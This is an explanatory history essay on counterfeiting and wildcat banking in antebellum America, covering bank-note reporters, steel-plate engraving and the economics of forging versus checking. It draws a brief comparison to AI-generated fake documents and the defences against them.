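# How societies rebuilt trust when forgery became cheap: from wildcat banknotes to AI-made media and documents

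## What a forgery costs and what a check costs

Forgery is making a false note, document or recording that passes for someone else's work. When forging is hard, people can usually accept what a stranger hands them with little loss. When it becomes cheap, fakes spread and people begin to doubt genuine articles too. This happened with paper money in the United States in the decades before the Civil War (1861–65). In the 2020s, generative AI, software that produces text, pictures and sound on request, has made photographs, recordings and paperwork easy to fake. Responses to cheap forgery range from printed lists of known fakes to cryptographic signatures, and most either raise the cost of making a fake or lower the cost of spotting one.

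### How a private bank note worked

The early federal government struck coins but left everyday paper money almost entirely to private banks. Virtually every bank issued its own notes from 1786 to 1863, according to Weber (2014), *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems*. There were 24 banks in 1800, 328 in 1830 and about 1,500 in 1860. Until 1850 their notes made up more than two-thirds of the paper money and coin held by the public.

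A bank note was the issuing bank's promise to redeem it by paying specie, meaning gold or silver coin, to whoever brought it to the bank's counter. Banks mostly put notes into circulation by lending them. Borrowers spent the notes, storekeepers spent them again, and a note could pass through many hands and several states before anyone redeemed it. No central bank or government insurance backed the notes. *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States* (Dwyer, 1996) explains that their ultimate guarantee was the value of the bank's assets, very little of which was coin. An example balance sheet in the article shows $5,000 of specie against $50,000 of notes.

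Away from the bank that issued it, a note usually bought less than its face value. The shortfall was called the discount, and a note without one was at par. At a discount of 1.5 per cent, $100 of Indiana notes fetched $98.50 of coin in New York. Most of that gap covered the trouble of sending the notes back to Indiana and the interest lost on the way. Dillistin's *Bank Note Reporters and Counterfeit Detectors* describes an English traveller who bought Cincinnati notes in Pittsburgh in 1817 at 5 per cent off and Louisville notes at 7.5 per cent off. The Louisville discount was larger because the city was 150 miles further away, not because he thought its banks were less safe. In 1842 a $1 Tennessee note was worth 80 cents in Philadelphia and a $1 Illinois note 50 cents. The Philadelphia Fed's *The State and National Banking Eras*, which gives these prices, attributes such gaps partly to distance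 and partly to doubts about the issuer.

### Genuine or sound

The Historic New Orleans Collection's *Nation of Counterfeiters* imagines a New Orleans merchant who takes a $100 note of the Bank of Memphis in payment for goods. The merchant needs to find out whether the note is genuine, meaning that the Bank of Memphis really issued it, and whether the bank is sound enough to pay out $100 in coin. A counterfeit is not genuine, however rich the bank may be, while a wildcat note is genuine but comes from an unsound bank.

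A wildcat bank issued real notes that it could not or would not redeem. The name apparently comes from Michigan in the 1830s, where bankers were said to have opened offices out where wildcats roamed. Few holders traveled to such remote offices to redeem their notes, so a bank could operate with little coin. Nobody could tell how much coin a bank held by studying its notes. Dwyer reprints the report of Michigan's bank commissioners about the Jackson County Bank. The teller pointed out nine boxes under the counter, each supposed to hold $1,000, and opened one, which looked full of silver half dollars. A commissioner then chose a box himself and found lead and tenpenny nails under a top layer of silver. The other seven were the same, except that one had broken window glass under the silver.

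In 1837 Michigan passed the country's first free banking law. Until then a bank had needed a charter, a separate act of the state legislature, and most banks of the period had one. Under free banking, anyone who met the published conditions could open a bank. The main condition was that the owners deposit bonds as security, generally state or federal ones, with the state banking authority, which signed the bank's notes and handed them over for issue. If the value of the bonds fell below that of the notes, the owners had to add bonds or withdraw notes. If the bank refused to redeem its notes, the authority could close it, sell the bonds and divide the proceeds among the noteholders. Michigan also accepted mortgages on local land and personal guarantees as security, and the value of both was easy to inflate. New York and Georgia adopted free banking laws in 1838, and eighteen states had done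 so by 1860. Historians disagree about how much wildcat notes cost the public overall.

Security deposits and discounts both dealt with the soundness of banks. A doubtful bank's note still had a price, and someone could accept it at, say, 50 cents on the dollar. A forged note was worthless once detected, and whoever held it then lost the whole sum. Weber therefore judges the note system separately on safety and on counterfeiting, which he calls rampant. He checked a New York bank-note reporter (a periodical that listed discounts and described known fakes) for January 1854 and found counterfeits listed for 46 of the city's 58 banks. In South Carolina the figure was 14 of 19. These figures count the banks whose notes were forged, so they don't show what share of the notes in circulation was false.

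### Four kinds of bogus note

In Dillistin's strict sense, a counterfeit is a copy of a genuine note. A New York list from August 1830 included a warning about one such copy, a false five-dollar note of the Paterson Bank in New Jersey dated May 1, 1815.

A spurious note carries a real bank's name but a design the bank never issued. In the 1840s people passed professional-looking $50 and $100 notes of this kind under the name of the Bank of New York. Anyone who compared one with a real note of the same value would have seen the difference at once, but few people had a real one to compare. One publication simply told readers to "Refuse All" of the bank's notes in those two values.

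An altered note began as a real note, usually a worthless one from a failed bank, on which someone had replaced the bank's name with that of a sound one. On some notes of the Central Bank of Tennessee, at Nashville, forgers erased "Tennessee" and "Nashville" and printed "New Jersey" and "Hightstown" in their place. The altered notes kept their picture of cotton wagons drawn by oxen and mules, an unlikely scene for New Jersey.

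The fourth kind is the raised note, a genuine note changed to show a higher value. In February 1819 the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States paid 98 notes to their issuer, the Bank of the State of Georgia. Someone had turned fives into fifties and tens into hundreds, which raised their total face value by $6,210. The Georgia bank credited them all and objected about nineteen days later. It kept a register of the date, number, letter and amount of every note it had issued, and 23 of the false hundreds bore letters it had never used on a genuine hundred. In 1825 the Supreme Court decided against the bank, holding that an issuer "is bound to know its own paper." A bank in Huntsville, Alabama, had held the same notes earlier but had no such register.

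According to a contemporary count that Dillistin reprints, nearly 4,000 fraudulent notes were then in circulation, and little more than 200 of them were engraved imitations of genuine notes. Most of the rest were notes of failed banks with the name changed.

### The forger's sum and the holder's sum

Why fakes cluster on some notes and pass unnoticed on others comes down to two inequalities. Let V be the face value of a note, p the chance that a fake passes, c the cost of making it and L the expected punishment, spread over all the notes a forger makes. Forging pays when

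p × V > c + L.

For the person to whom someone offers the note, let s be the share of notes that are fake, d the chance that a check spots a fake, and k the cost of the check in time, skill or fees. Checking pays when

s × d × V > k.

Suppose 2 per cent of notes are fake, and a check costs 10 cents and catches 80 per cent of fakes. Checking a $10 note saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10, or 16 cents, so the check is worthwhile. Checking a $1 note saves only 1.6 cents, so a sensible shopkeeper accepts it without checking. The check breaks even on a note worth $6.25.

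Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fake costs the forger 50 cents to make and $1.50 in expected punishment. If nobody checks, p is close to 1 and any note above $2 is worth forging. Between $2 and $6.25, forging pays and checking does not. Fakes will accumulate in that range until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile, which for a $5 note happens when their share passes 2.5 per cent. If the cost of making a fake drops to 5 cents, the lower end of the range falls from $2 to $1.55, and punishment is almost all that still deters the forger.

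Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, work out a fuller version in which forgers choose how good a fake to make and holders choose how hard to look. Forgers keep entering the trade until it yields no profit, at the point where

f × x × Δ = c(q) + ℓ.

Here f is the fraction of fakes that pass, x the number printed, Δ the face value, c(q) the cost of production at quality q, and ℓ the expected penalty. Holders choose the effort e that minimises

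e + κ(1 − v)δΔ,

where κ is the share of fakes, v the chance of spotting one and δ the chance that the next person, or a bank, spots it.

The last term, δ, corrects the simple sum because a holder who misses a fake loses nothing if the next person misses it too. If the next person notices only half the time, checking the $10 note saves 8 cents instead of 16, less than the check costs, and the break-even note rises to $12.50. People therefore have less reason to check when others look less closely. Quercioli and Smith assume that people pass fakes on only by mistake, but some antebellum Americans did so knowingly. Dillistin quotes a judge who warned a jury against the "fatal error" of thinking that anyone handed a counterfeit had a right to pass it.

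The model's predictions fit modern American data reasonably well. Each year from 1990 to 2007, the public found about 2 fake $1 notes for every million in circulation, compared with 19 for the $5 note and a little over 70 for the $10 and the $20. People rarely check $1 notes, but forging them rarely earns enough to justify the risk of prison. Federal Reserve Banks sort the notes that commercial banks send in and catch fakes that everyone else has missed. The number they catch, relative to the number the public catches, is highest for the smallest notes, even though those fakes are the crudest.

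In the model, the share of fakes in circulation falls when notes are easier to check and rises when they are cheaper to forge. Stiffer punishment also lowers the share, though people then check less carefully. The 1990s offer a test, because forging became cheaper. Scanners and printers produced a quarter of the fake $5 notes that reached the public in 1995 and 85 per cent by 1998. Police seized about 90 per cent of counterfeit dollars before they reached the public around 1970–85, but only about 20 per cent after 2000. Canada made forging more expensive in the 1970s by introducing multicoloured notes, and for a while the rate of passed fakes fell by 93 to 99 per cent, depending on the denomination.

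Only about one dollar note in 10,000 is counterfeit today, and Quercioli and Smith say that much higher rates would affect the value of the notes themselves. This happened in the 1850s. The 1854 banknote reporter that Weber used told readers they had "better refuse all 5s" from the Webster Bank in Boston. Refusing a note is easier for the person at the counter than checking it, but it leaves the loss with people who own genuine fives.

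### What AI changed

Making a fake was never very expensive. An anonymous New York bank teller wrote in 1853 that a man altering notes needed a few chemicals, good glue, a pair of scissors, a deft hand and some hours for the work. AI has removed most of the need for skill and time. *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026) quotes the mortgage attorney Peter Idziak, who says that changing a bank statement used to take a graphic designer and now takes a request to a chatbot. In September 2026 Google's image models cost between 3.4 and 13.4 cents a picture, according to Moda's *Nano Banana 2 vs Nano Banana Pro vs Nano Banana 2 Lite*, and one of them was free in Google's Gemini app. Complete synthetic identities cost more, but *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports them on sale for as little as $200.

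When c is only a few cents and a loan or a large payment is at stake, the forger's inequality shrinks to p × V > L, so only a low chance of passing and the fear of punishment can deter the forger. Meanwhile, inspection by eye has stayed slow and become less reliable. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) paid three experienced loan reviewers $25 or $30 each to review one applicant's file of more than 40 documents, all of them forged. Only about one judgement in ten cited a real trace of the forgery. The test was small, had no genuine files for comparison, and was run by people from a company that sells fraud detection. However, in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) found that the image models available at the start of the year copied the surface of identity documents but not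 the structural details that a forensic examiner tests.

From 1826, printed guides called banknote reporters made it easier for Americans to check notes, while steel-plate engraving made notes harder to forge. Americans also tested a bank's soundness by sending its notes back to it for redemption. After 1863, they replaced the patchwork of notes with a uniform national currency and set up the Secret Service. Forged one- and two-pound notes troubled the Bank of England between 1797 and 1821. Much later, manufacturers designed colour copiers and image software to recognise banknotes and block copying. Defences against AI-made fakes now include detection software, forensic teams, photographs and videos that carry a signed record of their origin, and the European Union's digital identity wallet. In 2026, Australian lenders were also trying to get income figures from sources other than the applicant's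 payslip.

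## Bank-note reporters and counterfeit detectors, 1826 to 1866

Brokers who bought out-of-town bank notes were the first to publish prices for them. In 1786, when the country had three banks, Jacob Reed of New York advertised cash for Philadelphia notes "at a moderate discount." Later brokers often also sold lottery tickets and accepted distant notes as payment. Their price lists moved into the newspapers. One of the earliest regular lists began on July 14, 1819, in a New York paper called *The American*, where a Wall Street broker named Martin Lee corrected it twice a week. It listed Baltimore notes at a 3 per cent discount, according to the American Numismatic Society's *Mahlon Day's Originary Counterfeit Detecter, 1828*. News from further away was scarce. That November *The American* published one gentleman's opinion of Ohio's banks, in which he rated seven "Good," five "Decent," four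 "Middling" and four "Good for nothing."

A list of discounts was little help against forgery. Warnings about fakes ran as separate newspaper notices, whenever an editor heard of one. In late 1805 two Boston newspaper publishers, Gilbert and Dean, gathered such warnings on a single sheet, and in June 1806 they enlarged it into a twelve-page pamphlet, *The Only Sure Guide to Bank Bills*. It covers forty-six banks, according to the American Numismatic Society's *Gilbert & Dean and Counterfeiting in Boston, 1806-1808*. They wrote that the workshop beside the ship had no windows on the false $10 note of a bank in Wiscasset, Maine, but clearly visible ones on the true note. A month later they added a postscript because "a new gang of villains" had appeared who were better workmen than the last. Dillistin found nothing further from the pair, and some twenty years passed before anyone published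 such a list on a regular schedule.

### Day, Bicknell, Van Court and Thompson

Mahlon Day, a New York Quaker who printed and sold children's books, began the *New York Bank Note List and Counterfeit Detecter* in late 1826. He had already printed a page of discounts and two pages of fakes in an almanac measuring 3½ inches by 2. The new publication cost $2 a year by mail. The oldest known issue, from April 14, 1828, turned up in a bundle given to the American Numismatic Society. Its first page gives the New York value of notes on more than a hundred banks, with "broke" or "uncer" (uncertain) beside those that had no price. The other three pages list over 800 fraudulent notes. The society owned a $2 note of the Merchants' Bank, dated March 1, 1826, that nobody there had taken for a counterfeit until they read Day's entry.

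Others soon copied the idea. Robert Bicknell, a Philadelphia lottery broker, started a reporter in July 1830. Two years later he offered his lists as a pamphlet and sold about 25,000 copies in seven months. John Van Court, a printer in the same city, took over another reporter in 1839 and ran it until the end of 1858. By then publishers were producing reporters in Boston, Buffalo, Chicago, Cincinnati, Detroit, Pittsburgh and St. Louis, and at least two reporters were printed in German.

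John Thompson became the best known publisher of bank-note reporters. He was a Massachusetts farmer's son who had taught school and sold lottery tickets before he opened a broker's office on Wall Street in 1832. The Library of Congress' *For the Latest on Counterfeit Money* dates his reporter to 1836, but Dillistin found its prospectus in a newspaper of December 31, 1841, announcing the first issue for the following week. Thompson promised to point out unsafe banks "regardless alike of the favor or ill-will of the great financiers." He claimed a circulation of 50,000 in April 1852 and 100,000 by March 1855.

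### A page from 1849

An 1849 issue of Thompson's reporter lists banks by state. Its entry for the Farmers' and Mechanics' Bank of Burlington, Vermont, gives the discount on the bank's notes, a quarter of one per cent, and names the president, John Peck, and the cashier, C. F. Warner, whose signatures a genuine note should carry. It then lists nearly a dozen fakes by denomination. For some, it gives the plate letter, date and payee. For others, it describes the picture, such as a woman caressing an eagle on a $5 note, or a figure of Hope on a $50 note, with a stag at one end and a woman with her foot on a globe at the other.

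In other entries on these pages, the clue is an error in the bank's name. A false note of the Bank of Brattleboro' read "Brattleborough," and Thompson warned readers to beware of notes that read "Bangor Bank," since the real one was the Bank of Bangor. He advised readers to hold many altered notes to the light, because erasing a name thinned the paper. The most useful entry is for the Battenkill Bank in Manchester, Vermont, whose cashier had written in October 1848 that the bank had never issued a $3 note. Anyone who read that could refuse every $3 note on the bank without knowing anything about engraving. The entry for a $10 note on a bank in Saco, Maine, gave readers nothing to check: "an alteration; description not known."

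If a bank had failed, the single word "Closed," "Broke" or "Fraud" replaced all this. On the front page Thompson printed the "Latest Counterfeits," with page numbers, and a general warning about pasting, in which forgers tore up several notes of one kind and pasted the pieces together to gain about one extra note in ten. He also asked bank officers to check what he had printed about their banks and to write to him, at his expense, with corrections. Much of what he knew about fakes therefore depended on the banks' willingness to tell him.

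A list of known fakes could not help a shopkeeper spot a forgery that had not yet reached the publisher. John S. Dye, another New York publisher, therefore described the genuine notes of about 1,200 banks in his *Bank Note Plate Delineator* of 1855, so that a shopkeeper could reject any note that did not match. Ordinary detectors, Dye wrote, could only "cry thief after the goods have been stolen." His method worked well against spurious and altered notes but poorly against close copies, and the book needed updating for every new design. Within two years J. Tyler Hodges had published much the same book under his own name, including the misprint "Central Bakk." A Cincinnati firm went further in 1859, when it took Thompson's list of genuine notes, changed the cover and pasted a slip of paper over his name.

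### Checking a note at the counter

Suppose a Philadelphia shopkeeper in 1849 took a $5 Vermont note from a stranger. Van Court's detector had tabs by location, according to the Library Company's *Counterfeit Prevention and Detection*, so the shopkeeper could find Vermont quickly. The shopkeeper would look up the bank, make sure it had not closed, and subtract the discount, which at a quarter of one per cent was just over a cent. The next steps were to compare the note with the fakes listed under "5's," check the officers' names, and examine the note by the light from the window.

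Merchants also judged notes by wear and pin holes, a test that did not come from any book. According to William Graham Sumner's 1896 history of American banking, they trusted a worn and dirty note more than a clean one because wear was a sign of long and successful circulation. Banks filed notes on slender pins, so a note with many holes had often been through a bank, and its genuineness was, in Sumner's word, "ratified." Merchants were relying on the judgement of tellers, who saw far more notes than they did. The test was weakest against the most common kind of fake, a real note on which a forger had changed the bank's name, because the note kept its holes and dirt.

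Sumner estimated that the whole inspection took two or three minutes, and thought that people who had to do business this way "had no money" in any useful sense. The inspection could also leave doubt about a note. In January 1842, the geologist Charles Lyell offered several dollar notes as a deposit at a Philadelphia lending library. The woman at the counter consulted her "Detector," hesitated, and accepted them on condition that when he returned the books he would take back the same notes and pay her in cash.

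Her customers probably paid with fewer unfamiliar notes than the thickness of the book suggests. Bodenhorn (2023), in *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes*, used records of the notes that banks held on one another and the books of a small note broker. He found that most notes circulated within about 50 miles of the issuing bank and that few travelled as far as 200. A storekeeper would come to know the local notes by sight and needed the reporter mainly for unfamiliar ones. In 1864 a supporter of national currency complained that a businessman in New York or New England had to judge a thousand different kinds of note. Bodenhorn's evidence suggests that this complaint exaggerated the daily work.

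Some merchants cared more about whether they could pass a note on than whether it was genuine. According to a report in The E-Sylum, a newsletter for collectors of books on coins and paper money, the historian Stephen Mihm described businessmen who admitted in court that they would rather accept a counterfeit on a good bank than a real note on a bad one, because it would be easier to pass on. For them, a bank-note reporter was useful mainly for judging which notes its other readers would refuse.

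### Prices, and the danger of an old copy

Subscribers to Sheldon's reporter, which started in Chicago in 1853, paid more for more frequent updates. A year's subscription cost $1 for monthly issues, $1.50 for twice-monthly, $2 for weekly and $4 for twice-weekly. Each monthly copy therefore cost a little over 8 cents and each weekly copy under 4. The loss from one rejected $5 note equaled the price of two and a half years of the weekly edition, so the price probably kept few storekeepers from subscribing.

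Detectors had to be current because people assumed a note was good if no counterfeit of it was listed. A merchant would take a bank's ten-dollar note if the list showed no false tens for that bank, but a copy two months old left out any forgery issued since it was printed. It also quoted prices for banks that had since collapsed. Bicknell's firm printed a warning on the cover of its issue of July 1, 1841 that once the next number appeared, this one would be of no value and would only deceive anyone who consulted it. In 1859 the bankers Gwynne and Day estimated that at least ten new altered or spurious notes had come out every week during the past year. At that rate, a monthly subscriber's copy lacked about forty of them by the time the next one arrived.

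Readers evidently took the advice and threw old copies away. Anastasius Nicholas of New York published more than 600 weekly issues, but Dillistin found only four after searching libraries across the country. He found none of the more than 350 issues of a German-language reporter.

### How many fakes

In December 1853, Willis & Co., Boston brokers who published their own bank-note reporter, counted 887 counterfeits and alterations of New England bank notes. Massachusetts banks accounted for 280 of these, including 78 on Boston banks, and Providence banks accounted for 138.

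The count of nearly 4,000 fraudulent notes quoted in the previous section comes from Gwynne and Day's *Descriptive Register of Genuine Bank Notes* of 1859. They had a motive for stressing how few of these were true copies, since they were selling descriptions of the genuine notes. But their total is consistent with Day's 1828 list, which included over 800 fakes when the country had about 330 banks. By 1859 there were about 1,500 banks. Both counts come to about two and a half known fakes per bank, which suggests that forgery grew roughly in step with banking.

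Both figures count descriptions in lists that accumulated entries over time. Thompson's 1849 issue still describes a false Vermont $5 note dated 1826. Publishers also liked to report large numbers. When one issue of Peterson's detector announced 66 new counterfeits, a Philadelphia rival went through them and found some 40 "almost grey with age."

A much higher estimate has lasted longer. The U.S. Secret Service's *Counterfeit Division* states, without a source, that one-third to one-half of the currency in circulation during the Civil War was counterfeit. The U.S. Marshals Service gives "an estimated one-third" by the 1860s. According to The E-Sylum's *Fred Reed on the Big Lie About Counterfeiting in the U.S* (2011), the collector and columnist Fred Reed traced the claim through Secret Service publications to William P. Wood, the first chief of the service. Reed thinks Wood failed to suppress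 counterfeiting and excused himself by exaggerating the problem he had inherited. But Reed is hostile to Wood, who may not have been the first to guess so high. A review of Mihm's book, Early American Crime's *Counterfeiting in the Early United States*, mentions estimates from the period ranging from 10 to 50 per cent and describes them as probably exaggerated.

The claim that a third of notes were fake is hard to believe. In the shopkeeper's calculation from the previous section, raising the share of fakes from 2 per cent to a third would make checking worthwhile for any note worth more than 38 cents, so no sensible person would have accepted even a $1 note without looking. Yet in 1855 a writer urging the Massachusetts legislature to restrict small notes complained that people did not look. "Who stops even to examine?" he asked. "Who does not 'go it blind?'" He was campaigning, but his complaint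 would have been odd if every third note was bad.

The quantities also cast doubt on the one-third figure. Massachusetts banks had about $17 million of notes in circulation in 1853. For a third of the combined total to be false, there must have been another $8.5 million in fakes, or 1.7 million notes at an average of $5. That is some 6,000 copies of each of the 280 kinds of fake then known on those banks. A forger with an altered plate could have printed that many, but much of the trade consisted of changing old notes by hand, one at a time.

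The one-third figure may have come from confusing varieties of notes with numbers of notes. The Secret Service page gives a figure of 7,000 varieties of genuine bills. Adding Gwynne and Day's 4,000 fraudulent varieties makes 36 per cent of all varieties fake, although any one of those fakes might have existed in only a few dozen copies. There is no evidence that Wood reasoned this way, but the calculation shows how someone reading a bank-note reporter could have arrived at "a third."

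A reviewer of Mihm's book in The E-Sylum (2007) estimated that about one in five notes in his own collection were fake. Even this share is probably too high for notes in circulation, because banks redeemed and cancelled their genuine notes, while forged notes had no issuer to redeem them. The true share is unknown, but it was certainly well above the 0.001 per cent that a government survey found in 1911.

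### Paid to praise, paid to keep quiet

The reporters' worst failures were in their judgments of whether banks were sound, which readers could not check. "Puffing" a bank meant recommending its notes or quoting them at a flattering price, and "blowing" it meant warning the public. Publishers could charge for puffing a bank or for not blowing it.

A wildcat banker needed strangers to accept his notes. Strangers consulted a bank-note reporter, and a listing at a 1 per cent discount was enough to make the notes pass. In 1841 a New York newspaper warned that some counterfeit detectors were published by "mercenary brokers" who would praise any distant bank to get its notes into circulation, in return for a deposit of $500 or $1,000.

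When the Litchfield Bank in Connecticut suspended payment in 1858, investigators obtained a memorandum from its cashier that accounted for $833.66 paid to New York detectors. Monroe had received $33.66, Dye $166.67 and Taylor $133.33, and the same men had shared another $500 hidden in the engraver's bill. The cashier added that the bank's first owner had agreed to pay them $1,000 "not to blow the bank." The Dye in the memorandum is very probably John S. Dye, who had by then published the *Delineator* and given public lectures on how to recognise bad notes.

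The other case comes from a Cincinnati newspaper. In June 1859 police arrested a man named Williams, the proprietor of the "Manufacturers' Bank" at Hartford, Indiana. Apart from about $600 in its own notes, the bank's assets were a trunk, two shirts, a vest and two sections of a flute. Williams had mistaken the officers for financiers and explained the business to them. The engraving had cost $165, and printing $70,000 of notes, at a quarter of a cent on the dollar, would have cost $175. He said his partners had also paid $1,900 to a New York detector to "quote the money right." If Williams was telling the truth, the favourable listing cost more than five times as much as engraving and printing the notes.

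Even without bribes, many publishers had a conflict of interest, because they were brokers themselves or had brokers correct their lists, and those brokers bought notes at the printed prices. Thompson attracted the most suspicion. He went bankrupt in August 1857, after the failure of the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company, which was based in Cincinnati. Thomas Lord, who ran a rival detector in the same city, announced that several "wild-cat" banks had collapsed with Thompson because only a quotation in Thompson's columns had kept them in business.

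Publishers who did speak out risked being sued for libel. Thompson printed that people were calling some of the Shoe and Leather Bank's $50 and $100 notes counterfeit, that its own officers could not be sure which were good, and that he saw no reason why a court might not close the bank at any time. The bank sued him for libel. Thompson tried to have the complaint thrown out but lost, and lost again on appeal. The two sides dropped the case in December 1865.

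### Did the lists help the forgers?

In a January 1843 letter to the *New York Herald*, a writer signing himself "A Struggling Dealer" called the detectors "false guides" and thought that dealers would examine money more carefully without them. He had a point about altered notes, which appeared faster than anyone could describe them. A dealer who checked only the list would accept any that were too new to be in it. But getting rid of the lists, as he proposed, would have left each dealer knowing only about the fakes he had already seen.

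Counterfeiters could use the detectors too. Mihm tells of a gang that printed notes with a three-legged horse. The detector described the flaw, which warned merchants but also showed the gang what to fix. The problem was worse with Thompson's *Autographical Counterfeit Detector*, a book of facsimiles of more than 1,500 bank officers' signatures. The Library Company says that many people at the time thought it more useful to counterfeiters than to businessmen, and Dillistin was surprised that anyone had published it. Dye claimed in an 1856 lecture that the idea of describing counterfeits had come from a counterfeiter in Philadelphia.

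### A hundred dollars on Bentonville

William Fowler's memoir *Ten Years in Wall Street* (1870), which Dillistin quotes at length, describes a New York stock broker who relied on a bad quotation. In October 1857, during a financial panic, the broker held a $1,000 promissory note from a man who could not pay. A stranger offered him ten cents on the dollar for it and counted out $100 in suspiciously new fives and tens on the Bentonville Bank of Illinois. When the broker objected, the stranger produced a bank-note reporter published the day before, which quoted the notes at a 1 per cent discount. At that rate they were worth $99, and the broker let the stranger take the promissory note.

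A dealer in western money told the broker that the notes would not sell in New York and sent them to a correspondent in Chicago. The correspondent went to Bentonville and found three houses and a grocery store on the prairie, about ten miles from the railroad, with the bank at the back of the grocery. The bank had suspended business, and its president and cashier had left for Chicago. The correspondent offered 2 per cent of face value, or $2, and charged $15 for his trip, which left the broker $13 out of pocket on notes that had been worth $99 on paper.

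Fowler printed the story thirteen years later and gives the letter only as "something like" what arrived, so he may have embellished the details. He does not say that the bank had paid for its quotation, and in that month a listing could become false overnight. People still relied on reporters because checking a bank in person was expensive. Sending someone to Bentonville before accepting the notes would have cost $15 to protect $100, which is worth doing only if the chance that the notes are worthless is above 15 per cent. A printed discount of 1 per cent implied a much lower chance. A list of counterfeits would not have helped, because these were genuine notes from a wildcat bank.

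### The honest publishers

Even after collecting all these scandals, Dillistin concluded that several publishers could not be bought, and he thought better of Thompson than of any other. Some evidence supports him. Waterman Ormsby, a bank-note engraver, treated Thompson's as the standard work in 1852, and so did Hoyt Sherman, a banker in Des Moines, whose teller kept a copy within reach. According to the *New York Herald*, Thompson refused when the Jacksonville Bank of Florida tried to get into his list months after the legislature had annulled its charter. Van Court wrote in July 1858 that he had received no more than one or two improper offers in twenty years. He suggested that crooked bankers knew it would be useless to ask, though he had an interest in saying so.

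Merchants kept buying the reporters. H. H. Camp, a Milwaukee banker, recalled that a storekeeper or a peddler on the prairies would as soon have done without scales or a yardstick as without a recent reporter. Camp thought discounts had cost people little compared with counterfeits and failed banks, the two dangers the reporters were supposed to guard against. Robert Adams, a congressman whose father had been a merchant in Philadelphia, held up a copy of Van Court's in the House in 1894 and called the subscription "a tax on every merchant and storekeeper." His father had told him they all had to pay it.

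In January 1866 Hodges's firm cut its reporter from weekly to monthly, explaining that national banks were replacing state ones and that counterfeiters had less to work with. A federal tax of 10 per cent on state bank notes took effect that year, and most of the surviving reporters closed within a few years. Thompson's became a bank directory and then a trade newspaper, *American Banker*, which is still in business.

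## Steel-plate engraving and the rise of altered notes

Some twenty years before Mahlon Day published his first list of fakes, Jacob Perkins, an inventor from Newburyport, Massachusetts, was already trying to print notes that forgers could not copy. In an 1806 pamphlet about his bank-note plate, he complained that counterfeits of a new bank's notes sometimes appeared before anyone could examine the real ones.

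### The plate of fifty-seven dies

Engravers of the time cut designs by hand into soft copper plates, which soon wore out, and the replacements never quite matched. Pressly (2023), in *America's Paper Money*, describes a sheet of four $1 notes that Amos Doolittle of New Haven engraved in 1800 for a bank in Westerly, Rhode Island. "New Haven" has a capital H on the third note and a small one on the others, and the four portraits of George Washington differ slightly. Because genuine notes varied like this, a small irregularity did not prove that a note was forged.

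Perkins built his plate from fifty-seven hardened steel dies, each an inch thick and carrying one piece of the design, and locked them together in an iron frame. The printer could replace one die, such as the one with the bank's name, so the same design could serve every bank. For the most difficult parts, Perkins cut letters and crossing lines into the edges of small steel wheels, hardened the wheels, and rolled them back and forth under a heavy lever until the pattern stood out on the plate. He then engraved by hand across the rolled pattern. A counterfeiter had to reproduce both the pattern and the hand engraving and line them up correctly.

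Steel plates lasted much longer than copper ones, so genuine notes now looked alike and any difference made a note suspect. The process was also expensive to set up. Perkins admitted that it was so long and laborious that it paid only for a great many impressions, which suited a printer with many orders but not a forger with a short run. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plate cost $400 to make. A printer who made 100,000 notes from it would spend less than half a cent per note on the plate. A forger who passed 200 notes before a description appeared in a bank-note reporter would spend $2 per note, so he would lose money on every $1 note even if nobody caught him.

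In June 1806 Gilbert and Dean's guide reported that most Massachusetts notes under $5 came from Perkins's plates and that the legislature had ordered two newly chartered banks to use them. An act in the Massachusetts General Court's *Laws Passed at the Session Commenced on the Twenty-Fifth of January, 1809* extended the order to every bank in the state. From July 1, 1809, all their notes from $1 to $5 had to come from his plates. Fives also needed a second engraved pattern, the check plate, on the back, which most American notes then left blank. Perkins gave a $10,000 bond as security for supplying the banks on agreed terms. The act also set a $20 penalty for paying out small notes from banks in other states, except the Bank of the United States, so a Boston shopkeeper could expect small notes to follow one pattern. Maine was part of Massachusetts until 1820, and its legislature's *An Act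 additional to regulate Banks and Banking* of 1834 still required Perkins's check plate on larger notes.

A memoir published a few months after Perkins's death in 1849 said that no counterfeiter could match his plate. But Dillistin says that forgers copied the notes printed from it, as they did practically every other kind. The American Numismatic Society shows a false $1 note of the Union Bank of Boston made in 1807 by Stephen Burroughs, one of the most prolific counterfeiters in the country.

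Steel plates did not protect against a dishonest banker. The Farmers' Exchange Bank of Gloucester, Rhode Island, adopted them in 1806, when counterfeits of three of its denominations were in circulation. Andrew Dexter, a speculator, then gained control of the bank. From the spring of 1808 he issued far more notes than it could redeem, to pay for a grand building in Boston.

### Pictures from stock

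Perkins wanted every bank to use the same design, so that people could spot irregularities even on notes from banks they did not know. The banks wanted pictures that advertised their town or trade. Perkins obliged them with a process he named siderography. An engraver cut a picture into soft steel, which was then hardened. A press rolled a cylinder of soft steel over it, which left the picture in relief on the cylinder. Once hardened, the cylinder pressed the same picture into as many printing plates as the firm wanted.

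Pictures also made notes harder to copy by hand, since a forger had to imitate an artist's personal style. But engraving firms built up stocks of pictures and sent salesmen around the country with samples, and the same scene could appear on notes from Georgia, Massachusetts and Michigan. Good engraving also became cheap. In 1853 Rawdon, Wright, Hatch & Edson of New York offered to engrave the plates and print 30,000 sheets of notes for $3,425, or about 1.3 cents per dollar of the notes' $270,000 face value. Any customer the firm accepted could have the best engraving in the country, and firms accepted founders of wildcat banks.

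### New names on old notes

An anonymous New York bank teller explained in 1853 why forgers were giving up copying notes. A copy took great care and expensive tools, and people often detected it before the forger had issued enough "to well pay the printer." Altering a note took no engraving, because a professional had already done it.

The teller thought this was a fairly new branch of the trade, but Gilbert and Dean had listed altered notes in 1806, including a $50 note made from a $5 and a $10 note made from a $1. All the examples Dillistin quotes from them are raised notes. To put a new name on a note, forgers needed notes from failed banks, and no American bank failed until 1809. After the crash of 1837, such notes were plentiful. Better engraving made copying less attractive, but it explains only part of the change, because bank failures also gave forgers well-engraved paper at almost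 no cost.

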